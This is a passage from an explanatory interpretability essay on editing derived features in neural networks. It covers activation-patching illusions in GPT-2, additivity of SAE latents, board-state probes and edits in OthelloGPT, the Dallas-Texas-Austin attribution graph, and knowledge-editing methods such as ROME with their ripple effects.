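Patching all the MLP neurons, which includes everything that normally distinguishes the two orders there, slightly increases the preference for the correct name. But patching a single direction nearly halves that preference. Most of this effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, as the explanation predicts. MLPs have many disconnected directions. GPT-2 Small's have 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity can't affect anything later.

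The paper treats the residual-stream direction as a success because other evidence shows that name movers read the order from there. But this direction also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Such a result is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the original definition of an illusion can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the illusions seen in practice to how the earlier paper trained and evaluated its directions. Geiger coauthored both papers. The reply disputes the label "illusion" more than the arithmetic, since the diagonal edit still works through an entry that is 0 on normal inputs.

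The supervised directions are less exposed to this problem because they are averages of real activations, and nobody optimised them to change the output. Still, edit accuracy alone wouldn't reveal a dormant pathway, so the evidence about which attributes the name movers read is also important.

### Do the effects of parts add up?

Editing a derived feature through its parts is easier to plan if the effect of changing several parts is the sum of their separate effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* tests whether effects add in this way in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, across six behaviours including indirect object identification, factual recall and subject-verb agreement. For each prompt, the researchers removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents at one layer. They used the results for 256 subsets to fit a formula that adds up a fixed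 effect for each latent, then tested it on 128 others. Their main measure is the share of the variation in the output that the formula fails to predict.

The toy network's conjunction neuron outputs 1 if both blue and square remain and 0 otherwise. The best additive formula predicts ¾ when both remain, ¼ when one does and −¼ when neither does, so it is wrong by ¼ in every case. Its average squared error is 1/16, which is one third of the output's variance of 3/16.

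The language models were much closer to additive. The median share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For indirect object identification, it was 4.2% in Gemma and Llama and 1.5% in Mistral. Adding a term for each pair of latents accounted for roughly three quarters of the remainder on this task. Across all 18 combinations, pair terms raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996.

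Part of this additivity comes from the choice of latents. The researchers compared the latents with random rotations that split the same total contribution, in the same subspace, into 16 different vectors. The latents had a lower median unexplained share in all 18 comparisons, though the gap varied. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 2.2% for the latents and 12.0% for the rotations. For indirect objects in Gemma, it was 2.1% and 2.4%, on a smaller sample of prompts.

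In Gemma, the unexplained share for indirect objects fell from 22.6% at layer 9 to 7.3% at layer 29. Random rotations usually showed the same trend, so the trend partly reflects how little computation remains after a late layer. Smaller edits were usually more additive. When the removed contributions were halved, the unexplained share fell in eight of the nine combinations tested.

These averages can hide the interaction that matters for a particular derived feature. Suppose 14 other latents each add 1 to the output independently, and blue and square affect it only through the conjunction neuron. The unexplained share is then 1.7%, within the range found in the language models. But adding the separate effects of blue and square still predicts twice their actual joint effect. Someone who wants to edit a conjunction through its parts therefore has to test those parts together, even if the model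 looks almost additive overall.

Replacing Mary with Anna also requires adding something that was not active before, and additions were much less predictable in the one experiment that tried them. The researchers tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, on 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula failed to predict 64% of the variation in accuracy, and including terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. The pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 on chemistry questions but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 on law. Because the directions enter at different layers, each one can change the computation that later ones act on, which makes this case harder than changing several features of a single activation.

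## The Othello board: editing a state computed from moves

A network trained on the board game Othello computes the state of the board's 64 squares from a list of moves. This state has far more possible values than the order of the names in GPT-2 Small, which has only two. The rules of the game determine the correct state after any list of moves, so researchers can check every reading and edit of it.

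In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network had eight layers, activations with 512 entries and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its only task was to predict the next move, without access to the rules or the board.

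The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one of them, the error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define games of this kind by a starting board and two rules. An update rule U gives the board after each move,

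Bₖ = U(mₖ, Bₖ₋₁)

where mₖ is the k-th move, and a validation rule gives the legal moves on any board. The state of every square is therefore a derived feature, a function of the moves and the update rule. With a different update rule, the same moves would give a different board.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. About 47% of squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would misclassify about 24%. The linear probes had therefore learned little about colour, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

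In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
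| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Each description of a disc is the XOR of the other with whose turn it is:

| Black to move | Disc is black | Disc is yours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third column is the XOR of the first two, and the second is the XOR of the first and third, so logic alone gives no reason to call either description basic. If a network stores "yours" (y) and "Black to move" (t) along separate directions, a linear probe can't read the colour, but a nonlinear probe can compute it as y + t − 2 × ReLU(y + t − 1). The nonlinear probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network itself computes colour.

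Other evidence also suggests that the network itself represents discs as "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend to every other move, and so collect either the current player's moves or the opponent's. This representation is also useful for predicting legal moves, because a move's legality depends on which discs are the opponent's, not on their colour. Still, Nanda and colleagues warn that what counts as a natural feature can depend on the observer. They give the example of a neuron that stores the square of a distance, which looks like a nonlinear representation of distance but is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

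The choice matters less for editing a single disc. If the turn is held fixed, changing black to white is the same as changing "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. But changing whose turn it is would be ambiguous, because the edit could either keep each disc's colour and swap "mine" with "yours", or keep those labels and swap the colours.

### Editing one square

Both papers changed the network's representation of one square and checked whether its predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. The score compares the N legal moves on that board with the network's N most probable moves. For example, if the legal moves are C3, D6 and F5 and the network's top three are C3, D6 and E2, there are two errors, because E2 is illegal and F5 is missing.

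Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until their nonlinear probe's output matched the new colour. They did this at a chosen layer and again at every later layer, and got the best results when they started at the fourth. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Each row below averages 1,000 cases.

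| Edit | Method | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, reachable board | Gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, unreachable board | Gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc | Adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc, after move 30 | Adding a direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Errors come in pairs, because every illegal move in the top N replaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

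No legal game leads to the boards in the second row. After the first move, for instance, the board always has four black discs and one white, so an edit that leaves three black and two white produces an impossible board. The network therefore cannot switch to the representation of some other game, and has to combine the edited square with the other squares in a way that never occurred in training. Nanda and colleagues used the same general design but gave no separate figure for unreachable boards.

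In all of these experiments, the move list still determines the original board, not the edited one. The predictions match the edited board anyway, so later computation mostly uses the stored value. Neither method selected edits by their effect on the output, unlike the search that found a dormant pathway in GPT-2, so their success is less likely to be an artifact.

An edit to one square may still disturb others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the other squares, but this didn't clearly help. Edits starting at the fifth layer averaged 0.22 errors without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight.

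### Recomputing the square

The edits in the table cover several layers because later layers can restore the original value. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. The network stopped reversing the edit after they repeated it at more layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to edit enough layers to change the predictions. They suggest that later layers may use information left over from earlier ones, or that the network may repair its computation after an edit.

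Later layers can undo an edit by recomputing what was edited. Suppose each of the first four layers adds 1 to the reading for "yours" on some square, and a negative reading means "mine". Reversing the sign after the first layer changes the reading from 1 to −1, but the next three layers raise it to 2. Reversing it after the third layer changes the reading from 3 to −3, and the fourth layer raises it only to −2, which still means "mine".

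An edit can also fail because it is made too late in the network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time, replacing the board after one possible move with the board after another. This worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no apparent effect on the prediction, although linear probes there recovered the board with 99.5% accuracy. The network has probably computed the legal moves from the board by that point.

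Hazineh and colleagues also trained a single-layer network. It made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, but editing its representation of the board did not affect its predictions. A board feature that can be read from two networks can therefore serve as a unit in only one of them.

The effect of an edit thus depends on the layer as well as the direction. In the cholesterol example, editing the stored total likewise affects only components that read it, not those that add up the parts. In Othello, the parts are the moves, which later layers can still access through attention.

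The network also has ways to predict moves other than through the stored board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the full board right. It may use shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. The last row of the table shows that edits to the board still worked at that stage, so the shortcuts don't replace the board entirely.

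### A board built from local rules

A program would update the board one move at a time, for up to 60 moves. The network has only eight layers, so it can't do this. If the board is complete at the fifth layer, for example, only later layers can use the completed boards from earlier moves, and by then the current board has already been computed.

The network can easily compute whether a square is empty, because a square is empty until someone plays there. Nanda and colleagues could classify squares as empty or occupied with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. Computing who owns an occupied square is harder. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues conclude in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that the network probably combines many local rules that are often but not always right. One rule is roughly "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, move B4, C4 and D4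 towards 'yours'". This rule gives the wrong result if B4 or C4 is "mine". In those cases, the network reaches the correct state only in later layers.

Other neurons take the computed state of the squares as input. A move is legal because of a pattern on the board, such as a line of opposing discs that ends in one's own disc, and Othello has 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues found neurons that detect groups of patterns that make the same move legal. In the fifth to seventh layers, these neurons covered 75% of all patterns with an F1 score above 0.99.

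In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used small decision trees to describe neurons in terms of the state of each square, the move just played and the discs it flipped. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern that made a move legal. Outside the central sixteen squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern was present, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons are fairly specific to their pattern, but the network can usually predict the move without them.

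The network computes a square's state with local rules, but this doesn't show that the square is a poor unit. One reader of the work on heuristics pointed out that any fast parallel circuit, including one for adding numbers, looks like many local checks. For the square to be a unit, later layers must read its state as one quantity, however it was computed. The pattern neurons and the edits both suggest that they mostly do.

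Flipped discs complicate this further. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can detect which discs the latest move flipped. Such a disc now belongs to the player who just moved, so from the next player's perspective it is normally "yours", and "flipped" is a special case of "yours". Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc reduced the average number of errors, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49.

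This could mean that later layers use "flipped" separately, or that its direction overlaps with the one for "yours". *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) removed the overlap by making the "flipped" direction perpendicular to the "yours" direction. If later layers read both features, changing a square from "yours" to "mine" without changing "flipped" gives them contradictory information. The low error rates suggest that this rarely affects which moves the network ranks highest.

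### Whether the square splits

"E4 is yours" looks like a conjunction of "E4" and "yours". But a sum of separate directions for squares and owners would lose information. The sum of "E4", "yours", "D3" and "mine" is the same whichever of the two squares is yours. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found a structure that avoids this problem. It combines a vector for the square with a vector for the owner:

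d(square, owner) = W(u ⊗ v)

Here u represents the square and v represents its owner. The tensor product u ⊗ v contains every product of an entry of u with an entry of v, and the matrix W turns these products into a direction in activation space. The directions for all the squares therefore have a common structure, much as the representations of the days of the week lie on a circle. "E4 is yours" can still act as one quantity, but a list of unrelated directions would miss this structure.

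SAEs divide the board differently. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs each for Othello and chess and evaluated them with two measures. Coverage is the average, across facts about squares such as "E4 has a black disc", of the best F1 score any single latent achieves. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be recovered from all latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some such fact.

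| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE results | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between the two measures indicates that the SAEs often spread a square's state over several latents. For example, a latent that is active on half of the boards with a black disc on E4, and on no other boards, has an F1 score of only 0.67, but two such latents can cover every case. Karvonen and colleagues took activations only from positions where White was about to move, so "white" and "mine" are identical in their data. They found that interpretable latents usually represent discs relative to the player to move, as the linear probes do.

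Editing results from chess support the same conclusion. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited the board representation in a 12-layer network trained on online chess games played by people and bots. Edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, measured by the probability of legal moves, compared with 41% for edits based on SAE latents. They also found that the probe weights for a piece and its colour together, such as a white knight, were close to the sum of the weights for "white" and "knight". The representation of a white knight on a given square therefore splits into parts more easily than the representation linking a square to its owner.

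SAEs can still help with other tasks. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal Othello moves by measuring how much the activation changes from one move to the next. The measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time on ordinary activations and 75% with the best of eight kinds of SAE. They did not test whether editing the SAEs' latents changes the network's play.

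### What carries over to language models

The Othello experiments show that a trained network can store a derived feature in a form that later layers use and researchers can edit one square at a time. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they represented the board in similar ways. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found, using real games, that networks also represent the board in chess.

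But random Othello is an unusually favourable case. The legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so training rewards the network for using the board as a complete summary of the game so far. Other information also helps predict moves in strategic play. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board.

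By contrast, the chess network of Davis and colleagues represented the same position consistently across different move orders. Its 94 million training games may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different tests. Lin and colleagues also caution that the Othello network may be too large for its task, with room for many separate rules that a language model would have to compress.

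Researchers first described Othello squares as "black" or "white", and they could discover their mistake because they knew every square's true state and could try a different description of it. In a language model trained on ordinary text, they may not know which variables to look for, and they often have no complete list of correct continuations to score an edit against.

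## Dallas, Texas and Austin: editing facts that follow from other facts

In Othello, the board follows from the moves by fixed rules, but much of what a language model outputs follows from facts it has learned separately. For example, it should complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", because Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. A model might reach this answer in two steps, with "Texas" as a derived feature in between, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

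*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looked for the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Finding "Texas" in an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contribute to a model's answer on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

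1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse replacement for the model's MLPs in which each feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run the model on the prompt with these features in place of the MLPs. Add error terms for whatever the features miss, and keep the attention patterns as they were. The output is then exactly the same as the original model's.
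3. For each pair of active features, multiply the earlier feature's strength by the weight connecting it to the later one. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses 20% of the behaviour explained.

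The graph doesn't show why attention heads moved information from one word to another. Matching the output on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the original model uses the same steps, so a graph is a hypothesis to test by editing that model.

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of features, and Lindsey and colleagues grouped them by hand. They found several features for contexts related to Texas, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. Each represented something narrower than the state, but together their main function on this prompt seemed to be representing Texas. Other groups were harder to define by what activates them. One feature is active on landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it in the "say Austin" group because it promotes "Austin" more strongly than any other word.

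In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and this group together lead to "Austin".

"Texas" is therefore a unit the researchers assembled from smaller ones, and it fails the test that a unit should not split. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate that the grouping takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt, and proposes grouping features by how they respond to test prompts instead. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of any edits, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

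### Swapping Texas for California

The first edits inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

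The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the corresponding "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so the input contradicted the edited value, as it did in the Othello edits.

Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed stronger edits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the computation this prompt triggers. If so, the later steps are better suited to states than to other places.

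Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut, in which "Dallas" supports "Austin" without going through "Texas". A successful swap doesn't show that the shortcut is weak. Suppose that "Texas" adds 2 to the score for "Austin", the shortcut adds 3, and "California" at normal strength adds 2 to the score for "Sacramento". (These numbers are invented.)

| Edit | Score for Austin | Score for Sacramento | Answer |
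|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 | Austin |
| Texas set to zero, California added | 3 | 2 | Austin |
| Texas set to −1 times its usual strength, California added | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | Sacramento |

In the last row, the swap works even though the shortcut provided most of the original support for "Austin". The negative setting removes "Texas" and also cancels part of the shortcut, so setting the group to zero better measures how much of the answer depends on "Texas".

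The experiment is still good evidence that later layers use the "Texas" features. When the researchers chose another state, the answer became that state's capital, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to cause. It is weaker evidence that the later layers use "Texas" as one quantity, because the researchers changed the whole group of features at once. One could test that by strengthening some features in the group, weakening others by a matching amount, and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

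The method has two other limits. The researchers held features before a chosen layer at the values set by the edit, which guaranteed some agreement between the graph and the edits. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. They also say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, later collaborated on replications and extensions. Anyone can suppress steps in the Dallas example using a public tool described in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

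### Writing a new fact into the weights

Making a model place Dallas in California on every prompt requires editing its weights. An influential early method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, partly to find out where models store facts.

Meng and colleagues first gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct completion is "Seattle". Adding noise to the activations for the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one activation at a time. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token (word or part of a word) of the name recovered 8.7 points. The contributions of MLPs mattered much more than those of attention at this position. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers take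 in a subject and output properties the model has learned about it.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of one such MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk ≈ v. To move Dallas to California:

1. Run the model on short texts ending in "Dallas" and average the MLP's neuron values at the name's last token. This gives the key k*.
2. Search for an output vector v* that makes the model complete "Dallas is in the state of" with "California". The search also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Dallas is a".
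3. Replace W with a matrix that returns v* for k* and disturbs other stored pairs as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Suppose the key for Dallas is (1, 0) and the key for Houston is (0.6, 0.8). Without C, the edit would move Houston's value by 60% of the change to Dallas's value, because the keys overlap. If C is computed from these two keys, C⁻¹k* is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with Houston's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so Houston's value doesn't change. A real MLP stores many more keys than it has dimensions, so the formula can reduce such interference but not remove it.

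Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the original answer, that answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this figure to 40.4%.

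But each edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. An edited model can also add unsupported details. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

### Which other facts should change

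If an edit moves Dallas to California, several of the model's other answers should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call these changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The table shows how the six criteria in their benchmark, RippleEdits, apply to Dallas.

| Criterion | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Is Dallas among California's cities? | It should be |
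| Composition with a fact about the new object | Capital of the state containing Dallas | Changes to Sacramento |
| Composition with a fact about another subject | State containing the home city of the Dallas Mavericks | Changes to California |
| Subject aliasing | State containing "Big D" | Changes to California |
| Preservation | Dallas's other teams, after an edit that adds a new team | No change |
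| Relation specificity | Year in which Dallas was founded | No change |

Cohen and colleagues produced the test questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each of 54 relations, they decided by hand which other relations depend on it and wrote rules for deriving the new answers. The three sets of edits are 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random false facts and 1,000 false facts about popular subjects. For each model and method, they scored only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

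They compared ROME with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that can edit many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits. These are the average scores on GPT-2 XL:

| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Composition, new object | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Composition, another subject | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
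| Relation specificity | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

All three methods did well with aliases, scoring at least 86.8%. The low scores for relation specificity are consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that ROME hardly affected similar subjects. The formula protects other keys, such as Houston's, but all the facts about Dallas share one key, so changing its value can easily damage the year of founding along with the state.

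Memorised shortcuts could explain only some of the cases where an edit doesn't spread to related facts. If a model has memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas, moving Dallas to California could leave that answer in place. Cohen and colleagues looked at 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models and found that the models gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, the models gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or wrote something like "unknown", so many edits seem to disrupt related facts rather than leave them unchanged.

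The best results came from a method that doesn't change the weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", and then asked the question. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points across all six criteria and the three sets of edits. The same model can therefore work out many of these consequences when it reads the new fact, even though a weight edit doesn't produce them. But the prompt has to be repeated every time, and it doesn't always help. GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of a sample of questions about logical generalisation.

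Popular subjects were particularly difficult. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME's score for logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject, so an edit has more to update.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

These models are old, but newer work doesn't suggest the problem has gone away. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that edits can affect facts far from the intended ones, introducing false statements or lowering a model's general performance. It tries to predict this damage from how entangled the representations of two facts are in one important layer. On 11,427 facts, the rank correlation between its predictions and the observed effects was on average 62.2% higher than for an earlier method using gradients. This could help someone decide what to check after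 an edit, but it doesn't make related facts change as they should.

Other recent methods include *ACE* (2025), for questions that require several facts, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) runs RippleEdits on a kind of model that fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. On 100 edits to popular subjects, a version of MEMIT often failed to insert even the edited fact, because most of the names involved had several tokens. A correction made many more edits succeed, but the paper draws no strong conclusion about related facts because the scores before and after cover different edits.

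The same problem affects any comparison that scores only successful edits. Suppose one method succeeds on 20 easy edits and gets 60% of the related facts right. A second method does equally well on those 20 and also succeeds on 60 harder edits, where it gets 40% right. The second method averages 45% overall, so it looks worse even though it did at least as well on every edit.

### Editing the answer instead of the facts

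Moving Dallas determines the new answer to the original prompt, as long as the capitals stay the same. Editing the answer does not determine where Dallas is. Suppose someone makes a model complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Sacramento" and specifies nothing else. At least three results would fit:

| Question | Dallas moved | Texas has a new capital | Only this answer changed |
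|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| State containing Dallas | California | Texas | Texas |
| Capital of Texas | Austin | Sacramento | Austin |
| Capital of the state containing Houston | Austin | Sacramento | Austin |

The edit is an ambiguous manipulation, like lowering total cholesterol. The first two results are consistent sets of facts, though Texas and California would share a capital in the second. The third is inconsistent, but a weight edit could produce it by changing only the shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer. Testing the model only on the edited question can't distinguish the three results.

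Probabilities can rank the explanations, but they have to come from outside the edit. Someone who thought beforehand that a new capital for Texas was three times as likely as a new location for Dallas should still think so after the edit, because both changes imply the new answer.

### When the right consequences are undefined

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that such cases are common. Of the twelve open problems they list, the closest to the Dallas case is the problem of many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Even a simple edit can raise this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one,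 but it is often unclear which world that is.

In other cases, people can't say how much a belief should change. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the species being venomous should change too, but experts might disagree about the new value. For radical edits, such as making a model believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is hard even to list what would follow. For example, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

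Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model trained on text by many authors might simulate different people in different contexts, which would make it unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Or it might be more like a database, where whoever maintains it is responsible for keeping it consistent.

To separate these questions from how well edits work, Hase and colleagues built a setting with exact answers. They generated a corpus about an imaginary world from Wikidata, in which some facts make others more likely. For example, a person's place of education affects their probable occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this corpus and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, the Bayesian model gives the probability of an occupation by summing over places of education:

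p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

Suppose 60% of graduates from university A become politicians, and 10% of graduates from university B do. If an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended A and 5% likely that they attended B, the probability that they are a politician is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a small, restricted form of fine-tuning that performs about as well as ROME. In the cases where the Bayesian model changed its answer about a related fact, the two models agreed as follows:

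| Question | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The related fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |

In one example, a new place of education should have changed a writer's most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model didn't make this change. It also didn't assign a high probability to the statement that the edited fact "is true".

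The 1% result clearly shows that the edits didn't spread, for which there are two possible reasons. The model may have learned a connection between education and occupation that the editing method failed to use, or it may have memorised each person's occupation separately, leaving no connection to use. The second is plausible because the corpus mentions each person's occupation directly and can be memorised. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

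The experiment also tests inference in only one direction. In its Bayesian model, the probability that someone attended a particular school depends only on sentences about where that person studied. Editing someone's occupation therefore doesn't affect beliefs about their education, although a new occupation would normally be evidence about it. Hase and colleagues chose in advance which facts depend on which, so their standard doesn't address what to change when someone edits the derived fact. They note that other Bayesian models are possible, including ones that learn the dependencies from data.

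### Beliefs held and beliefs derived

Philosophers have studied similar questions in the theory of belief revision. The classical version, by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, concerns an agent who must keep their beliefs consistent when new information arrives. As Hase and colleagues describe it, the agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory and informational value, but there is no agreed standard for deciding which beliefs those are.

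In the classical theory, the belief set contains everything that follows from the agent's beliefs. "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin" is then a belief like any other, with no record of what it was derived from. Sven Ove Hansson and others developed another version that starts from a belief base, which contains only the beliefs the agent holds independently. All the agent's other beliefs are consequences of the base, and removing a belief from the base also removes anything that depended on it.

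Two agents can believe exactly the same things but have different bases:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In the base | Dallas is in Texas; the capital of Texas is Austin | The same two, plus: the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin |
| Only derived | The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin | Nothing further about this capital |
| After giving up "Dallas is in Texas" | No belief about the capital of Dallas's state | Still believes that it is Austin |

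If both agents already know California's capital and then learn that Dallas is in California, the first concludes that the answer is Sacramento, while the second has to resolve a contradiction.

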